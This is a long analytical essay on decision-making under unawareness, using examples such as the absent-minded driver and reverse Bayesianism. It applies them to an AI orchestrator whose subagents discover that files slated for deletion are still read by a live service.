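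A planner may also have every relevant fact in mind and fail to combine them. Suppose the orchestrator has noted that a live service reads from a certain folder and that this folder is part of the archive, but never concludes that deleting the archive will break the service. The model of Heifetz and colleagues cannot represent this lapse, because in it an agent that is aware of two events is automatically aware of their conjunction. Fagin and Halpern's model can, because it lists each statement an agent is aware of and may leave out the combination. The car wash question looks like a lapse of this kind. The effect on the plan is the same as if a fact had been missing, because the orchestrator never considered the branch in which deletion breaks the service.

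The hardest case is a catch-all clause, such as "If anything else comes up, stop and report." An orchestrator that adds this clause recognizes that its model may be incomplete. KU introspection permits this, since the agent knows that it is missing something without knowing what. In one sense the orchestrator's list of possibilities is now complete, because whatever happens is either on the list or "anything else". *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends catch-all propositions of this kind against the widespread view that they are defective. On her account, awareness growth is learning to make finer distinctions, so a subagent that finds the live service has divided a possibility the orchestrator already had.

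Even on that view, the catch-all provided for the service, but the orchestrator had not foreseen it in the sense that matters for choosing an action. The orchestrator could assign an action and perhaps a rough value to "anything else", but not the −20 that makes deleting this particular file a mistake. The uninformative remark is again a useful test. If someone had mentioned live services before the work began, the orchestrator might have replaced "stop and report" with "keep the original and carry on", which converts the file without interruption.

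The catch-all clause also works only if the subagent recognizes that something else has come up. The main rule is to convert files in the archive and delete the originals. A file that a live service reads is still in the archive, so the main rule, read literally, covers it and the catch-all never applies.

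## Why the optimality result does not cover what the model left out

When a subagent meets a situation the orchestrator didn't model, the plan can fail by assigning no action, or by assigning one only because the situation looks like one the orchestrator did model. The file example fits either description. The orchestrator's decision tree does not include the case where a live service is reading the file, yet the written instruction covers that file like any other.

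### No action, or an action that fits by accident

A subagent usually notices when its plan assigns no action. For example, it might be told to convert and delete a file, then find that the file is encrypted and that it cannot carry out the instruction. It cannot keep to the plan, so it has to do something the orchestrator did not choose, even if it only stops and reports. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin object that a policy of ignoring any growth in awareness and staying committed to the current plan is "not in general well-defined".

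A case that fits a rule by accident is easier to miss. For example, a file that a live service reads may have the same format as the other files in its folder. The absent-minded driver has one rule for two exits because he cannot tell them apart, but the subagent may be able to tell the two kinds of file apart easily, for instance because the operating system lists a process that has the file open. One rule covers both kinds only because the orchestrator did not distinguish between them.

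Let q be the probability, given everything the subagent has seen, that a live service reads the file in front of it. Deleting is worth 1 − 21q and keeping is worth 0.8, so the old instruction is still the better choice only while q is below about 0.95 per cent. If the file's access record puts q at 5 per cent, deleting is worth −0.05. A subagent that deletes anyway gives up 0.85, more than four times what deletion gains on a file that nobody reads. If it sees the service reading the file, q is 1 and deleting is worth −20. (Arriving at a value of q for a possibility that nobody had considered is a problem of its own.)

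The subagent can make this comparison only if its awareness has grown. A copy that, like the orchestrator, has not thought of live services will also compare 1 with 0.8 and conclude that the instruction is right. Asking copies to check a plan is therefore weak protection against its omissions, unless something in the copies' situation brings the missing possibility to mind.

### Which premise breaks

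The file example violates one of the three assumptions behind the optimality result, that the orchestrator and the subagent both work from one complete tree. The other two can hold. The orchestrator and the subagent can have the same payoffs, since the orchestrator would also assign a broken service a payoff of −20 if it thought of one, and the information sets in the orchestrator's tree need not overlap.

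This stops the proof at the step that turns any gain a lone executor could make into a better plan the planner could have chosen. That step makes the executor's action slightly more likely at the information set where the executor acts. A subagent that sees a live service reading the file can gain 20.8 by keeping it. The orchestrator had no information set for "a service is reading this file", so it could not have made keeping more likely there. It could have made keeping more likely for all files, but in its model this would have lost 0.2 for each file kept. The subagent's gain therefore doesn't show that the orchestrator chose badly among the plans it could conceive.

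Call the orchestrator's tree M and the tree with live services M′. If a plan is optimal in M, no executor can gain by deviating alone, provided that the gain is calculated in M. The same holds with M′ in place of M. But a subagent that has just discovered the service has a plan from M and calculates its gains in M′, so the result does not rule out that it could gain by deviating.

Piccione and Rubinstein call it a minimal principle of rationality that someone who has chosen an optimal strategy need not check it again during execution "unless there is a change in information or in preferences". Awareness growth does not fit neatly into either category. An executor learns from new information, in the usual sense, which branch of its tree it is on, and a complete plan already contains a response to that information. Discovering the live service adds a branch for which the plan has no response.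 The exception matters most for changes of this kind.

The result can also fail when the tree is complete. In Board's counterexample, the information sets overlap instead of partitioning the decision points, and a planning-optimal strategy is no longer action-optimal. Board also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

The driver who recognizes the first exit when he is there, but at the second thinks he could be at either, shows how this can happen. (This calculation uses the original payoffs and is not Board's own example.) His best plan is to continue when he recognizes the first exit and leave when he is unsure, which takes him home and is worth 4. At the second exit, he gives the two exits even odds because his plan takes him to both on every trip. If he is at the first, leaving gets him 0 and continuing gets him 4, because he would leave at the next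 one. If he is at the second, leaving gets him 4 and continuing gets him 1. Leaving therefore seems to be worth 2 and continuing 2.5. If he acts on this, he continues and ends up at the motel with 1, less than the 4/3 that a driver who recognizes neither exit can expect.

He overlooks what his own uncertainty implies. If he were at the first exit, he would know it, so being unsure means he is at the second. An executor cannot make this mistake when information sets partition the decision points, because it would be in the same state of mind at every point it considers possible.

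### A sign that the driver never imagined

Unawareness can also make information sets overlap. Suppose that a "last exit" sign stands at the second exit, and that it has never occurred to the driver in the bar that there might be such signs. (This variant and its arithmetic do not come from the literature on the driver.) He makes the usual plan to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which he values at 4/3. At the first exit there is no sign, but he isn't looking for one and learns nothing from its absence, so he continues with probability 2/3. If he reaches the second exit, he reads the sign, realizes where he is and leaves for home. On average he earns

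2/3 × 4 = 8/3.

A driver who knew about the sign when planning would continue at the exit without it and leave at the exit with it, earning 4. A driver who read the sign but still followed the original plan would earn only 4/3. Choosing again at the sign recovers half of the difference. The driver loses the other half at the first exit, before anything has surprised him. He sees the same stretch of road there as the aware driver, but only the aware driver can infer from the missing sign that he is at the first exit.

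Files that a live service is using might carry a lock marker. The absence of a marker is then good evidence that a file is safe to delete, but a subagent that has never thought of live services cannot use this evidence. It may also discover the possibility late. If it meets its first marker on the fortieth file, it has already deleted 39 originals without checking them, and changing the plan for the remaining files will not restore them.

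### Pure and partial unawareness

Whether a discovery upsets a plan depends partly on what the planner had unknowingly assumed. *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li, 2008) studies this with a decision maker who ranks bets before and after becoming aware of some uncertainty.

In one of Li's examples, Bob, who has never thought of earthquakes, considers a bet that pays him $10 if it rains and costs him $10 if it doesn't. He may take the bet to pay $10 whenever it rains, whatever else happens. Li calls this pure unawareness. Learning about earthquakes then divides "rain" into "rain with an earthquake" and "rain without one", whose probabilities add up to his old probability of rain. His old beliefs remain intact, and he only lacked the ability to bet on earthquakes or form beliefs about them.

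Alternatively, Bob may implicitly assume that there will be no earthquake, so that his "rain" really means "rain without an earthquake". Li calls this partial unawareness. When Bob learns of earthquakes, he discovers that his old possibilities were only some of the possibilities. Li assumes that his original valuation of a bet lies between what the bet is worth if the overlooked cases turn out well for him and what it is worth if they turn out badly. It follows that

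μ₁(E) ≥ μ₂(E)

for every event E that he had in mind, where μ₁ is his belief before the discovery and μ₂ his belief after it. His old probabilities can only stay the same or fall. This restriction is weak, because it allows them to fall by different proportions.

Li illustrates this with an urn of red, black and white balls. Alex is unaware of the red balls because he is colour-blind, so he counts them as black or white. Suppose he would give each colour a probability of 1/3 if he were fully aware. While unaware, he could give black any probability between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on how he classifies the red balls.

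Suppose he confuses red with black, and so starts with a probability of 2/3 for black and 1/3 for white. One bet pays $10 if the ball is black, another pays $12 if it is white, and neither pays anything if it is red. At first the bet on black seems worth $6.67 and the bet on white $4. After he learns about the red balls, the bet on black is worth $3.33 and the bet on white still $4, so he reverses his choice. (The amounts are illustrative, but Li describes this kind of reversal.) He switches because he learns that his 2/3 for black included the probability of red, even though red does not directly favour either bet.

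Someone who knew about the red balls but gave them probability zero would not reverse in this way. Li uses a result by the game theorist Roger Myerson to show that if new information only leads such a person to give the red balls a positive probability, the odds between black and white stay the same, and so does the ranking of any two bets that pay the same if a red ball is drawn. Li therefore separates factual information, about which events have occurred, from awareness information, about which events belong in the model.

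The orchestrator that values deletion at 1 is partially unaware, because it implicitly assumes that nobody reads the old files. The orchestrator that knows from earlier archives that deletion is worth 0.97 on average, but not why, is closer to pure unawareness. If it learns that live services may read the old files, it can explain the missing 0.03, but its estimate stays the same and so it keeps its blanket rule.

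### Why unawareness favours flexibility

Economists usually treat dynamic inconsistency as a defect. Someone who expects to lack self-control tomorrow would like to commit themselves today. Li argues that when the inconsistency comes from partial unawareness, people want flexibility instead. A person who expects to understand more tomorrow would rather leave room to override today's choice, because they will choose with better information.

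This is consistent with the argument that the absent-minded driver has no reason to abandon his plan. Letting him override it at an exit would gain nothing because he knows nothing about the road that he did not know in the bar, whereas a subagent that has found a live service knows something about the task that the orchestrator did not.

Li's planner can anticipate that it will change its mind, but not how, so it cannot write the change into the plan. Some changes also involve actions the planner could not have considered. Li's example is Charlie, who is deciding whether to walk in the park and is unaware that it might rain. Taking an umbrella might be his best option, but it doesn't occur to him. In the file example, a subagent that knows about the service could point the service to the converted file and then delete the original. This would be worth nearly 1, more than either action the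 orchestrator compared. Li concludes that a planner in this position cannot specify a contingent plan that yields the best option in every scenario.

The case for flexibility relies on assumptions in Li's model that may not hold for a real subagent. In the model, the decision maker's tastes stay the same, and it makes its second ranking with full awareness. A subagent's awareness may grow and still be incomplete. For example, it may discover that a service reads the originals and keep them all, without ever considering that a privacy law requires their deletion. It may also know more than the orchestrator about one file but less about the task, because it lacks much of the orchestrator's context. Li's argument supports leaving room for a subagent's judgment when the subagent shares the orchestrator's objective and its discovery bears directly on the action it has to take.

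### Strategies for a tree that can grow

If a plan cannot cover what the planner is unaware of, game theorists need another way to describe what an agent will do throughout a game. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) replaces the single game tree with a family of trees. In games where unawareness is the only misconception, the richest tree contains every physically possible path, and the others leave out some of its branches. Each of these poorer trees represents a view of the game that a player might hold or attribute to another player. When a player reaches a point in the richest tree, their information set may lie in a poorer one.

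A strategy specifies an action for each of the player's information sets in all of these trees. Since players may initially be unaware of some of these sets, Heifetz and colleagues note that they do not necessarily "own" their full strategy at the start. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, likewise argue that such a strategy is not an ex ante plan. They read it as a list of answers to questions about what the player would do if they considered a given set of points possible. An outside observer can write down the whole list, but the player can choose only a partial strategy, limited to the information sets they can conceive of.

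An orchestrator's advance plan is a partial strategy in this sense. The full strategy also includes what a copy would do after discovering the live service. The model is already disposed to respond in some way before anyone asks about it, but the orchestrator did not choose that response when it planned.

The formalism also describes how an action can fit the real game by accident. In one of Foo and Schipper's diagrams, a player has an action called "middle" but views the game through a tree that lacks it. When the player chooses "left" in this poorer tree, the player also moves left in the real one. Because choices made in the poorer tree are carried out in the real one, players' strategies may not lead to the points they expect.

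In a standard game, by contrast, the set of points a player considers possible always includes the point the player has actually reached. Deception can also cause the set to leave that point out. Board's *The Deception of the Greeks* extends the standard model to cases where a player observes a different action from the one taken. A subagent faces such a case if a tool reports that a failed conversion succeeded.

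A surprise may not reveal which possibility was missing. Heifetz and colleagues illustrate this with a decision maker who chooses between two policies on the advice of an expert with the same interests. Each policy is right in one state of the world. Choosing the wrong policy lowers both their payoffs by 1, and giving misleading advice lowers the expert's by another 10. The decision maker is aware only of the state in which the first policy is right. When the expert recommends the second, the decision maker can only conclude that the expert is behaving irrationally, and chooses the first. A decision maker who knew of the other state but gave it probability zero would have inferred that it had occurred and chosen the second policy. In a third version, the decision maker explains the advice by imagining a new state, but the wrong one, in which the expert's interests conflict with the decision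 maker's. The decision maker therefore still chooses the first policy.

A subagent that receives a "file in use" warning could dismiss it as a glitch, infer that a service needs the file, or invent another explanation, such as a leftover process from an earlier conversion. Only inferring that a service needs the file leads the subagent to protect that service.

These models fit a single subagent with an unbroken context better than a series of copies. They assume perfect recall, which, together with the other conditions on unawareness, implies that a player's awareness can only increase during play. Foo and Schipper state that their paper contributes nothing on absentmindedness except that perfect recall excludes it. They add that current models do not cover players who lose awareness. A series of copies can lose awareness between calls. If one copy discovers the live service and its report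 does not reach the others, the next copy starts as unaware as the first.

### When the old plan is still right

The planned action may still be the best one available after a discovery. In the file example, deletion is still best if the subagent can only delete or keep the file and q is below 0.95 per cent. That threshold depends on the damage. If deleting a file in use is worth −h, deletion is better as long as q is below 0.2/(1 + h), which is one in ten when h is 1. If the service could switch to the converted copy with only a small loss, so that deletion is worth 0.9, the subagent should delete the original even when it is certain that the service reads it.

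Macé and colleagues find a similar threshold in a game of Chicken, in which each of two drivers can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent can predict her policy perfectly. She plans to keep going whatever happens, expecting the opponent to foresee this and swerve. Then the opponent keeps going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some reckless opponents do so regardless of her policy. She loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves when the opponent keeps going. But if her policy were to swerve in that case, an ordinary opponent would keep going too. If she gives reckless opponents a prior probability p, she loses 10p on average with her old policy and 1 with the policy of swerving. The old policy, judged as a whole from the start, is still optimal unless p is above 1/10.

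The planned action also remains the best choice if the new possibility affects all the available actions equally and its discovery leaves the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged. The first condition holds, for example, if the subagent finds that the new storage is slower than anyone expected, which lowers the value of every converted file by the same amount whether or not the original remains. The urn shows why the second condition is needed, because Alex's two bets paid the same if the ball was red and he still reversed his choice.

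The comparison has to include any action that the discovery has made the subagent aware of. Suppose that, now that it knows about live services, the subagent can check whether a file is in use, and that each check lowers the payoff by 0.01. Checking prevents a loss of 20.8 whenever a service reads the file, so it is worthwhile when q exceeds 0.01/20.8, or about one file in two thousand. At q = 0.5 per cent, deleting without a check is worth 0.895, which is still better than keeping everything, but checking first and keeping only the files in use is worth 0.989.

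## How beliefs should change when a new possibility is discovered

A subagent that has just discovered live services needs an estimate of q, the probability that a service reads a given file, before it can choose whether to delete or keep that file. The orchestrator never considered the question, so it could not have given the subagent an estimate. Philosophers and economists have studied how far old beliefs constrain new ones in such cases, and have found only weak constraints.

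### Why conditioning cannot add a possibility

Suppose a subagent notices that something opened a file last night. It considers two explanations, a backup job with probability 0.6 and a virus scan with probability 0.4. The standard rule for learning is conditioning. After learning A, one should believe any proposition B to the degree

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the subagent learns that no scan ran last night, the probability that the backup job opened the file rises to 1. Conditioning only moves probability among explanations already in the model. If the subagent instead realizes that a live service may have opened the file, that explanation has no earlier probability to update. Including it from the start with probability zero would not help, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, therefore describe Bayesian learning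 as a process in which a person's universe shrinks.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson divide conditioning into certainty, which means becoming sure of what one has learned, and rigidity, which means leaving beliefs conditional on it unchanged. Rigidity makes conditioning conservative, and most proposals for awareness growth try to preserve something like it.

### Reverse Bayesianism

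In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies one consequence for every act a person can take. With two acts, deleting and keeping a file, and two possible consequences, success and failure, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence, a broken service, raises the number to nine, though the subagent can give probability zero to the three in which keeping the file breaks a service. Discovering a third act instead, such as pointing the service to the converted file, splits each of the original four states in two, because the new act could succeed or fail in each.

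They derive their rule for beliefs from assumptions about choice. At every level of awareness, the person maximizes expected utility. Two more axioms connect her choices before and after she discovers a new consequence:

- *Invariant risk preferences*: she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before.
- *Awareness consistency*: if two acts have the same outcome in every new state, she ranks them as she did when she considered only the old states.

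A similar axiom covers new acts. It follows that for any two old states s and t with positive probability,

π(s) / π(t) = π*(s) / π*(t),

where π is her belief before the discovery and π* her belief after it. Awareness consistency does most of the work. If the odds of s against t rose, some bet on s that had seemed slightly worse than a bet on t would now seem better, although the two bets pay the same in every new state.

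The same arithmetic applies to the opened file. Suppose the subagent gives the live service a probability of 0.20. That leaves 0.80 for the old explanations, and to keep their ratio of 3 to 2 it has to scale both by 0.8:

- backup job: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- virus scan: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- live service: 0.20

If the subagent later rules out the live service, conditioning divides 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8, which restores 0.6 and 0.4. The discovery runs this calculation backwards, hence the name reverse Bayesianism.

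The axioms do not determine the 0.20 assigned to the live service. If it were 0.01, the old explanations would have probabilities of 0.594 and 0.396, and if it were 0.90, they would have 0.06 and 0.04. The ratio is 3 to 2 in every case. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020) treats the undetermined probability as a key limitation and adds an assumption called act independence, which narrows down the revised beliefs but still requires the probabilities of the new events to be known.

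Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives a reason to set q above zero. If the subagent left its beliefs at 0.6 and 0.4, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a backup job opened the file, and 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a scan did. It would get its dollar back if either old explanation was right and lose it if a service opened the file, with no chance of a gain. The argument does not determine how large q should be, and the choice between deleting and keeping depends on whether q exceeds roughly one per cent.

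The axioms also exclude reversals like the one in Li's example of Alex, who is colour-blind and for whom discovering red balls changed which balls counted as "black". In Karni and Vierø's model, discovering a new consequence adds states outside the old ones and leaves the old ones unchanged.

### When the discovery bears on the old comparison

Steele and Stefánsson accept that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in that limited setting, but they reject it as a general requirement because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a best friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party.

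Suppose the person gave a probability of 0.6 to an affair and 0.4 to an ordinary friendship, now gives 0.20 to a party, and assumes that only ordinary friends would plan one. The remaining 0.80 is split in the old ratio, with 0.48 for an affair and 0.32 for friendship without a party. The party's 0.20 also counts toward friendship, which now totals 0.52 and is the likelier explanation. Steele and Stefánsson argue that physicists' relative confidence in hypotheses about the speed of light changed for a similar reason when Einstein introduced special relativity.

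Steele and Stefánsson consider several defenses of the rule. One is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition after the discovery, so no old ratio has changed. They find this ad hoc, and it leaves the rule applying to very little. Another defense divides the experience into a discovery, which preserves the ratios, and a separate lesson, which changes them. They object that nothing happens that could count as the separate lesson. It also does not help to say that the person has merely found a flaw in their earlier beliefs, since it took the growth in awareness to reveal the flaw.

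A weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, is consistent with the party example. It requires only that beliefs conditional on "how things were before" stay the same. Given that there is no party, the probability of an affair is 0.48/0.80, which is still 0.6. But the rule fails when a newly discovered distinction splits every old possibility. Suppose a cinemagoer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that the language might be simple or difficult. She expects the cinema's owner to choose simple language, which she associates with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. The rule would forbid any change in her confidence, because all the old possibilities remain and "how things were before" therefore covers everything.

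Mahtani gives an example in which the old probability ratios cannot all be preserved. Someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and an onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker therefore gives heads, tails and lion a probability of 1/2 each, but then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Reverse Bayesianism requires heads to remain as probable as both tails and lion, which is possible only if Stonehenge has probability zero. The sensible response is to leave tails at 1/2 and lower the probability of lion.

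In another of Mahtani's examples, which Pettigrew discusses, a guest hears someone singing in the shower and gives probability 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob, the only tenant the guest has thought of. It then occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. This case has the same structure as the coin example, with the landlord corresponding to heads, Bob to the lion and the other tenant to Stonehenge. But Pettigrew thinks the guest may reasonably give each of the three people probability 1/3. The landlord and Bob then remain equally likely, and a tenant becomes twice as likely as the landlord, whereas in the coin example heads and tails had to remain equally likely. The difference comes from what people know about coins and households, and no rule about the form of the discovery could capture it. Mahtani likewise concludes that no plausible restriction of reverse Bayesianism gives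 the right results.

Steele and Stefánsson keep a restricted version. The ratio of two propositions' probabilities stays the same if the discovery is irrelevant to how they compare and the probability of each, conditional on the previously recognized possibilities, has not changed. Because this follows logically from the conditions, the principle helps to recognize when old ratios will stay the same but does not require anyone to preserve them. For example, a tenant who realizes that the landlord might sell the flat has no reason to change the odds that the new neighbours will be noisy. Similarly, discovering live services gives the subagent no reason to change the odds between backup jobs and virus scans if the services are unrelated to both.

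Sometimes the mere fact that an agent missed something is evidence. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) describes an agent who thinks he is very likely aware of everything relevant. He sees a colleague take questionable actions and judges the colleague irrational. When he becomes aware of something new, he realizes that he had not fully understood the situation, and it becomes more likely that the colleague had good reasons. A subagent puzzled by an instruction could reason the same way. Discovering something it had missed might make it trust the instruction more, at least if the orchestrator could have known about it.

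### Extending the old beliefs before conditioning

A discovery often comes with evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient who assigns probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. He has no earlier probability for C2, so he cannot simply condition on the test result.

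Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, is to divide C's probability between C1 and C2 without changing the total, and then condition on the evidence. If C's 1/4 is split evenly, ruling out C2 removes 1/8. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 7/8 gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, because the evidence contradicts no part of either.

The rule does not determine how C's probability is split. If the patient assigned three-quarters of it to C2, he would end with 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13, which also satisfies the rule. When the evidence rules out part of every old possibility, the rule imposes almost no constraint. Suppose the cinemagoer learns for certain that the film's language is simple. Whether this favours a thriller depends on how likely she thinks simple language is in each genre, and her old beliefs did not cover that. The rule requires only that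 anything that had probability zero still has probability zero. Piermont compares such evidence to a paradigm shift and finds the flexibility appealing because it leaves room for further criteria suited to the situation.

### What the arguments for conditioning support

If a discovery only splits old possibilities into finer ones and provides no evidence, extended Bayesianism leaves every old probability unchanged. Pettigrew disputes even this. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give probability 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done if you had known of all four from the start. This raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

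Pettigrew then takes six arguments that all support conditioning as the way to update on new evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they support three different rules.

Two of the arguments compare plans for updating beliefs by their expected value, measured in practical benefit or in accuracy. With ordinary evidence, each state of the world determines what an agent will learn, and so what it would believe under each plan. But the states the agent had already conceived of do not determine how its awareness will grow, so it cannot calculate the plans' expected value, and the arguments do not constrain how its beliefs should change. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes.

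Another pair of arguments supports the Weak Reflection Principle, which says that current beliefs must be a weighted average of the beliefs one's plan could lead to. Someone who breaks it will accept bets that lose money whatever happens, or will hold beliefs that are less accurate in every case than some alternative set of beliefs. But the principle permits bizarre plans. A person who gives a probability of 1/2 to Jan being on the left could plan to drop to 5/12 after drawing one new distinction and rise to 7/12 after drawing another. Any strange revision could belong to a plan in which an opposite revision balances it, so no revision a person actually makes has to break the principle.

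The last two arguments use the old beliefs to evaluate new ones, without considering plans. When a discovery refines the old possibilities, the old beliefs come out best in this evaluation, so the arguments support Conservatism, which means keeping all the old beliefs. When a discovery adds a possibility outside the old ones, the old beliefs no longer cover everything that can happen. They therefore can't be used to calculate an expected value, and the result is again Anything Goes.

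Pettigrew concludes that Conservatism applies only while the old beliefs keep their authority. Beliefs tend to lose their authority when someone realizes they would have started with different ones had they been aware of the new possibility. The loss is usually local, so a discovery about Jan's politics doesn't affect beliefs about the number of white rhinos. Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when old beliefs should lose their authority, and that we can only describe when they tend to. One can also ask whether a plan would have been different had the planner been aware of the new possibility.

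### Experiments with people

People may follow reverse Bayesianism even if rationality does not require it. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two preregistered experiments. In the first, participants saw 20 draws from an urn containing two prizes, 80 and 190 tokens, at €0.05 per token. They estimated the probability of each prize and stated the price at which they would sell a gamble on the urn. The experimenters then revealed a second urn with a new prize, added its contents to the first urn and asked again. They had told one group that the original urn contained "two and only two prizes" and had warned the other that new prizes might appear. Within each group, the new prize was high for some participants and low for others.

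Reverse Bayesianism predicts that the ratio between the estimates for the two old prizes will not change. Becker and colleagues found no systematic deviation from this in either group. Before the surprise, participants on average gave an unseen prize a probability of zero. Afterwards, only some of those who had been warned expected further prizes. The warned participants also valued the gamble more highly, which suggests that the unknown made them hopeful rather than afraid.

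In the second experiment, participants drew coloured marbles from a digital urn one at a time and put each one back. They did not know which colours the urn contained. After every draw, they gave probabilities for the colours they had seen and for "any other possible color". They made a common error in ordinary Bayesian updating, but their beliefs again fitted reverse Bayesianism. About a third of participants still expected an unseen colour after the last draw.

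These urns are a favourable case for the rule. Adding red marbles to an urn does not change how many black and white ones it holds, so the surprise is irrelevant to the comparison between black and white, and Steele and Stefánsson would also preserve the ratio. The later version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), reports the same result when the new world contains elements of the old one. But when a complete change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. The results fit the restricted version of the rule better than the general one.

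### When an observation refutes the old model

Reverse Bayesianism suits discoveries that don't rule out the old possibilities, but some observations rule out everything the agent had considered. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, use the story of a governor in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. Locals bred snakes for the bounty, many of the snakes escaped, and the number of cobras rose. None of the causal models the governor had considered could produce this result. Once he observed it, they all had probability zero, so there were no ratios between their probabilities for reverse Bayesianism to preserve.

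In Halpern and colleagues' framework, an agent assigns probabilities to causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some variables depend on others. The agent also has fallback beliefs, which specify what it would believe after any observation, including one it had thought impossible. When its current models cannot explain what it sees, it takes the fallback probabilities of the models that can, and weights each by how likely that model made the observation. They treat the fallback beliefs as an analyst's description of how the agent would react, so the agent need not be aware of them in advance.

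Suppose a service fails just after a subagent deletes a file, and the orchestrator's model did not allow for such a failure. The subagent's fallback beliefs include two models, one in which the deletion broke the service and one in which a network fault did. Suppose also that a failure at that moment was 90 per cent likely under the first model and 10 per cent likely under the second. If the fallback beliefs gave the two models equal probability, the subagent ends with 0.9 for the deletion and 0.1 for the fault. If they gave the deletion 0.1 and the fault 0.9, it ends with 0.5 for each. The beliefs behind the old plan give no reason to prefer one result over the other.

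Revising beliefs this way may not lead to the truth. Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as one in which the action that looks best to the agent produces only observations that its beliefs can explain. They imagine a tribe that prays before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never learns that its belief is false. Similarly, if a subagent's tools report only free disk space, it will see what the orchestrator's model predicts after every deletion, even if services fail. In other cases, an agent's behaviour may never settle.

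### Two copies with different probabilities

Suppose two copies have the same instruction and the same beliefs about what opened the file, 0.6 for a backup job and 0.4 for a virus scan. Both then realize that a live service might have opened it. The first gives this new explanation a probability of 0.20, which lowers the other two to 0.48 and 0.32. The second gives it 0.005, which lowers them to 0.597 and 0.398. Both have kept the 3 to 2 ratio between the original explanations and avoided Pettigrew's losing bets. Yet if they can only delete or keep the file, the first should keep it and the second should delete it.

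The copies could also reach different beliefs by splitting an old possibility differently, carrying over different ratios, or having different fallback beliefs. Identical weights make large differences less likely, but they are still possible because each copy has seen different files and language models usually generate text with some randomness. A copy that deletes the file to serve the orchestrator's goals is acting as if q were low, even if it never writes down a probability.

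Some philosophers hold that only one set of beliefs is rational given a body of evidence. Pettigrew notes that awareness growth poses no special problem for them, because what one should believe depends only on the evidence, not on earlier beliefs. They would deny that two copies with the same evidence and different values for q can both be rational. But subagents working on different parts of a task seldom have the same evidence, and then even these philosophers would expect their beliefs to differ.

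An orchestrator that receives the two estimates therefore cannot conclude from the disagreement alone that either copy reasoned badly. It can look for more evidence, because both copies' models now include live services and ordinary conditioning works again. Suppose both copies see a process open the file a second time, which is 100 times as likely when a live service uses the file as when none does. The first copy's probability for a live service rises from 0.20 to about 0.96, and the second's from 0.005 to about 0.33. They still disagree, but both should now keep the file.

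## Keeping the plan, optimizing locally, or rebuilding the plan

In the file example, a copy that has a value for q can decide about its own file without considering what the other copies will do, because the payoffs of separate files add up. When the value of one copy's action depends on another's, each copy has to assume something about what the others will do after a discovery. It can keep to the old plan and trust the others to do the same. It can do whatever looks best assuming the others are still following the old plan. Or it can rebuild the plan by working out what would have been best for all the copies at the start if the model had included the newly found possibility, and then do its part of the rebuilt plan.

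### The driver reads a warning

The absent-minded driver shows how far apart these responses can be. Suppose that a flood has covered the highway beyond the second exit, so a driver who passes both exits spends the night stranded. That is worth −4 to him, where the motel was worth 1. A sign at each exit warns of the flood, but in the bar it had never occurred to him that the road might flood. (This variant and its arithmetic are an illustration and do not come from the literature on the driver.) The two signs are identical, so he still cannot tell which exit he is at. If he continues with probability p at every exit, a trip is now worth

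4p(1 − p) − 4p² = 4p − 8p².

If he keeps to the plan he made in the bar, with p = 2/3, he gets 8/3 − 32/9 = −8/9 on average.

Suppose instead that he chooses the best action for the exit in front of him and assumes that he still continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. As in the original problem, he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. Leaving is worth 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first, so on average it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth −4 at the second exit. At the first, it takes him to the second, where he leaves one time in three and drives on otherwise, which is worth 4/3 − 8/3 = −4/3. The average for continuing is

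(3/5 × −4/3) + (2/5 × −4) = −2.4.

He therefore leaves. But he reads the same sign and reasons the same way wherever he is, so he always leaves at the first exit and gets 0 instead of the 1.6 he expected.

Repeating this reasoning leads to a worse result. If he now assumes that he always leaves at the other exit, he must be at the first, since he would never reach the second. Continuing would then take him to the second exit, where he would leave and get home, which is worth 4. A driver who acts on this at both exits passes both and gets −4. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed a similar circularity in the original problem.

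In their own calculation, the driver's choice at the present exit also governs any later one. With α again the probability of being at the first exit, he maximizes

α(4p − 8p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 8p).

The slope of this expression is α(4 − 16p) − 8(1 − α). His belief matches his strategy when α = 1/(1 + p). The slope is then zero when 4 − 16p − 8p = 0, so p = 1/6. Continuing with probability 1/6 is worth 2/3 − 2/9 = 4/9 when evaluated from the bar.

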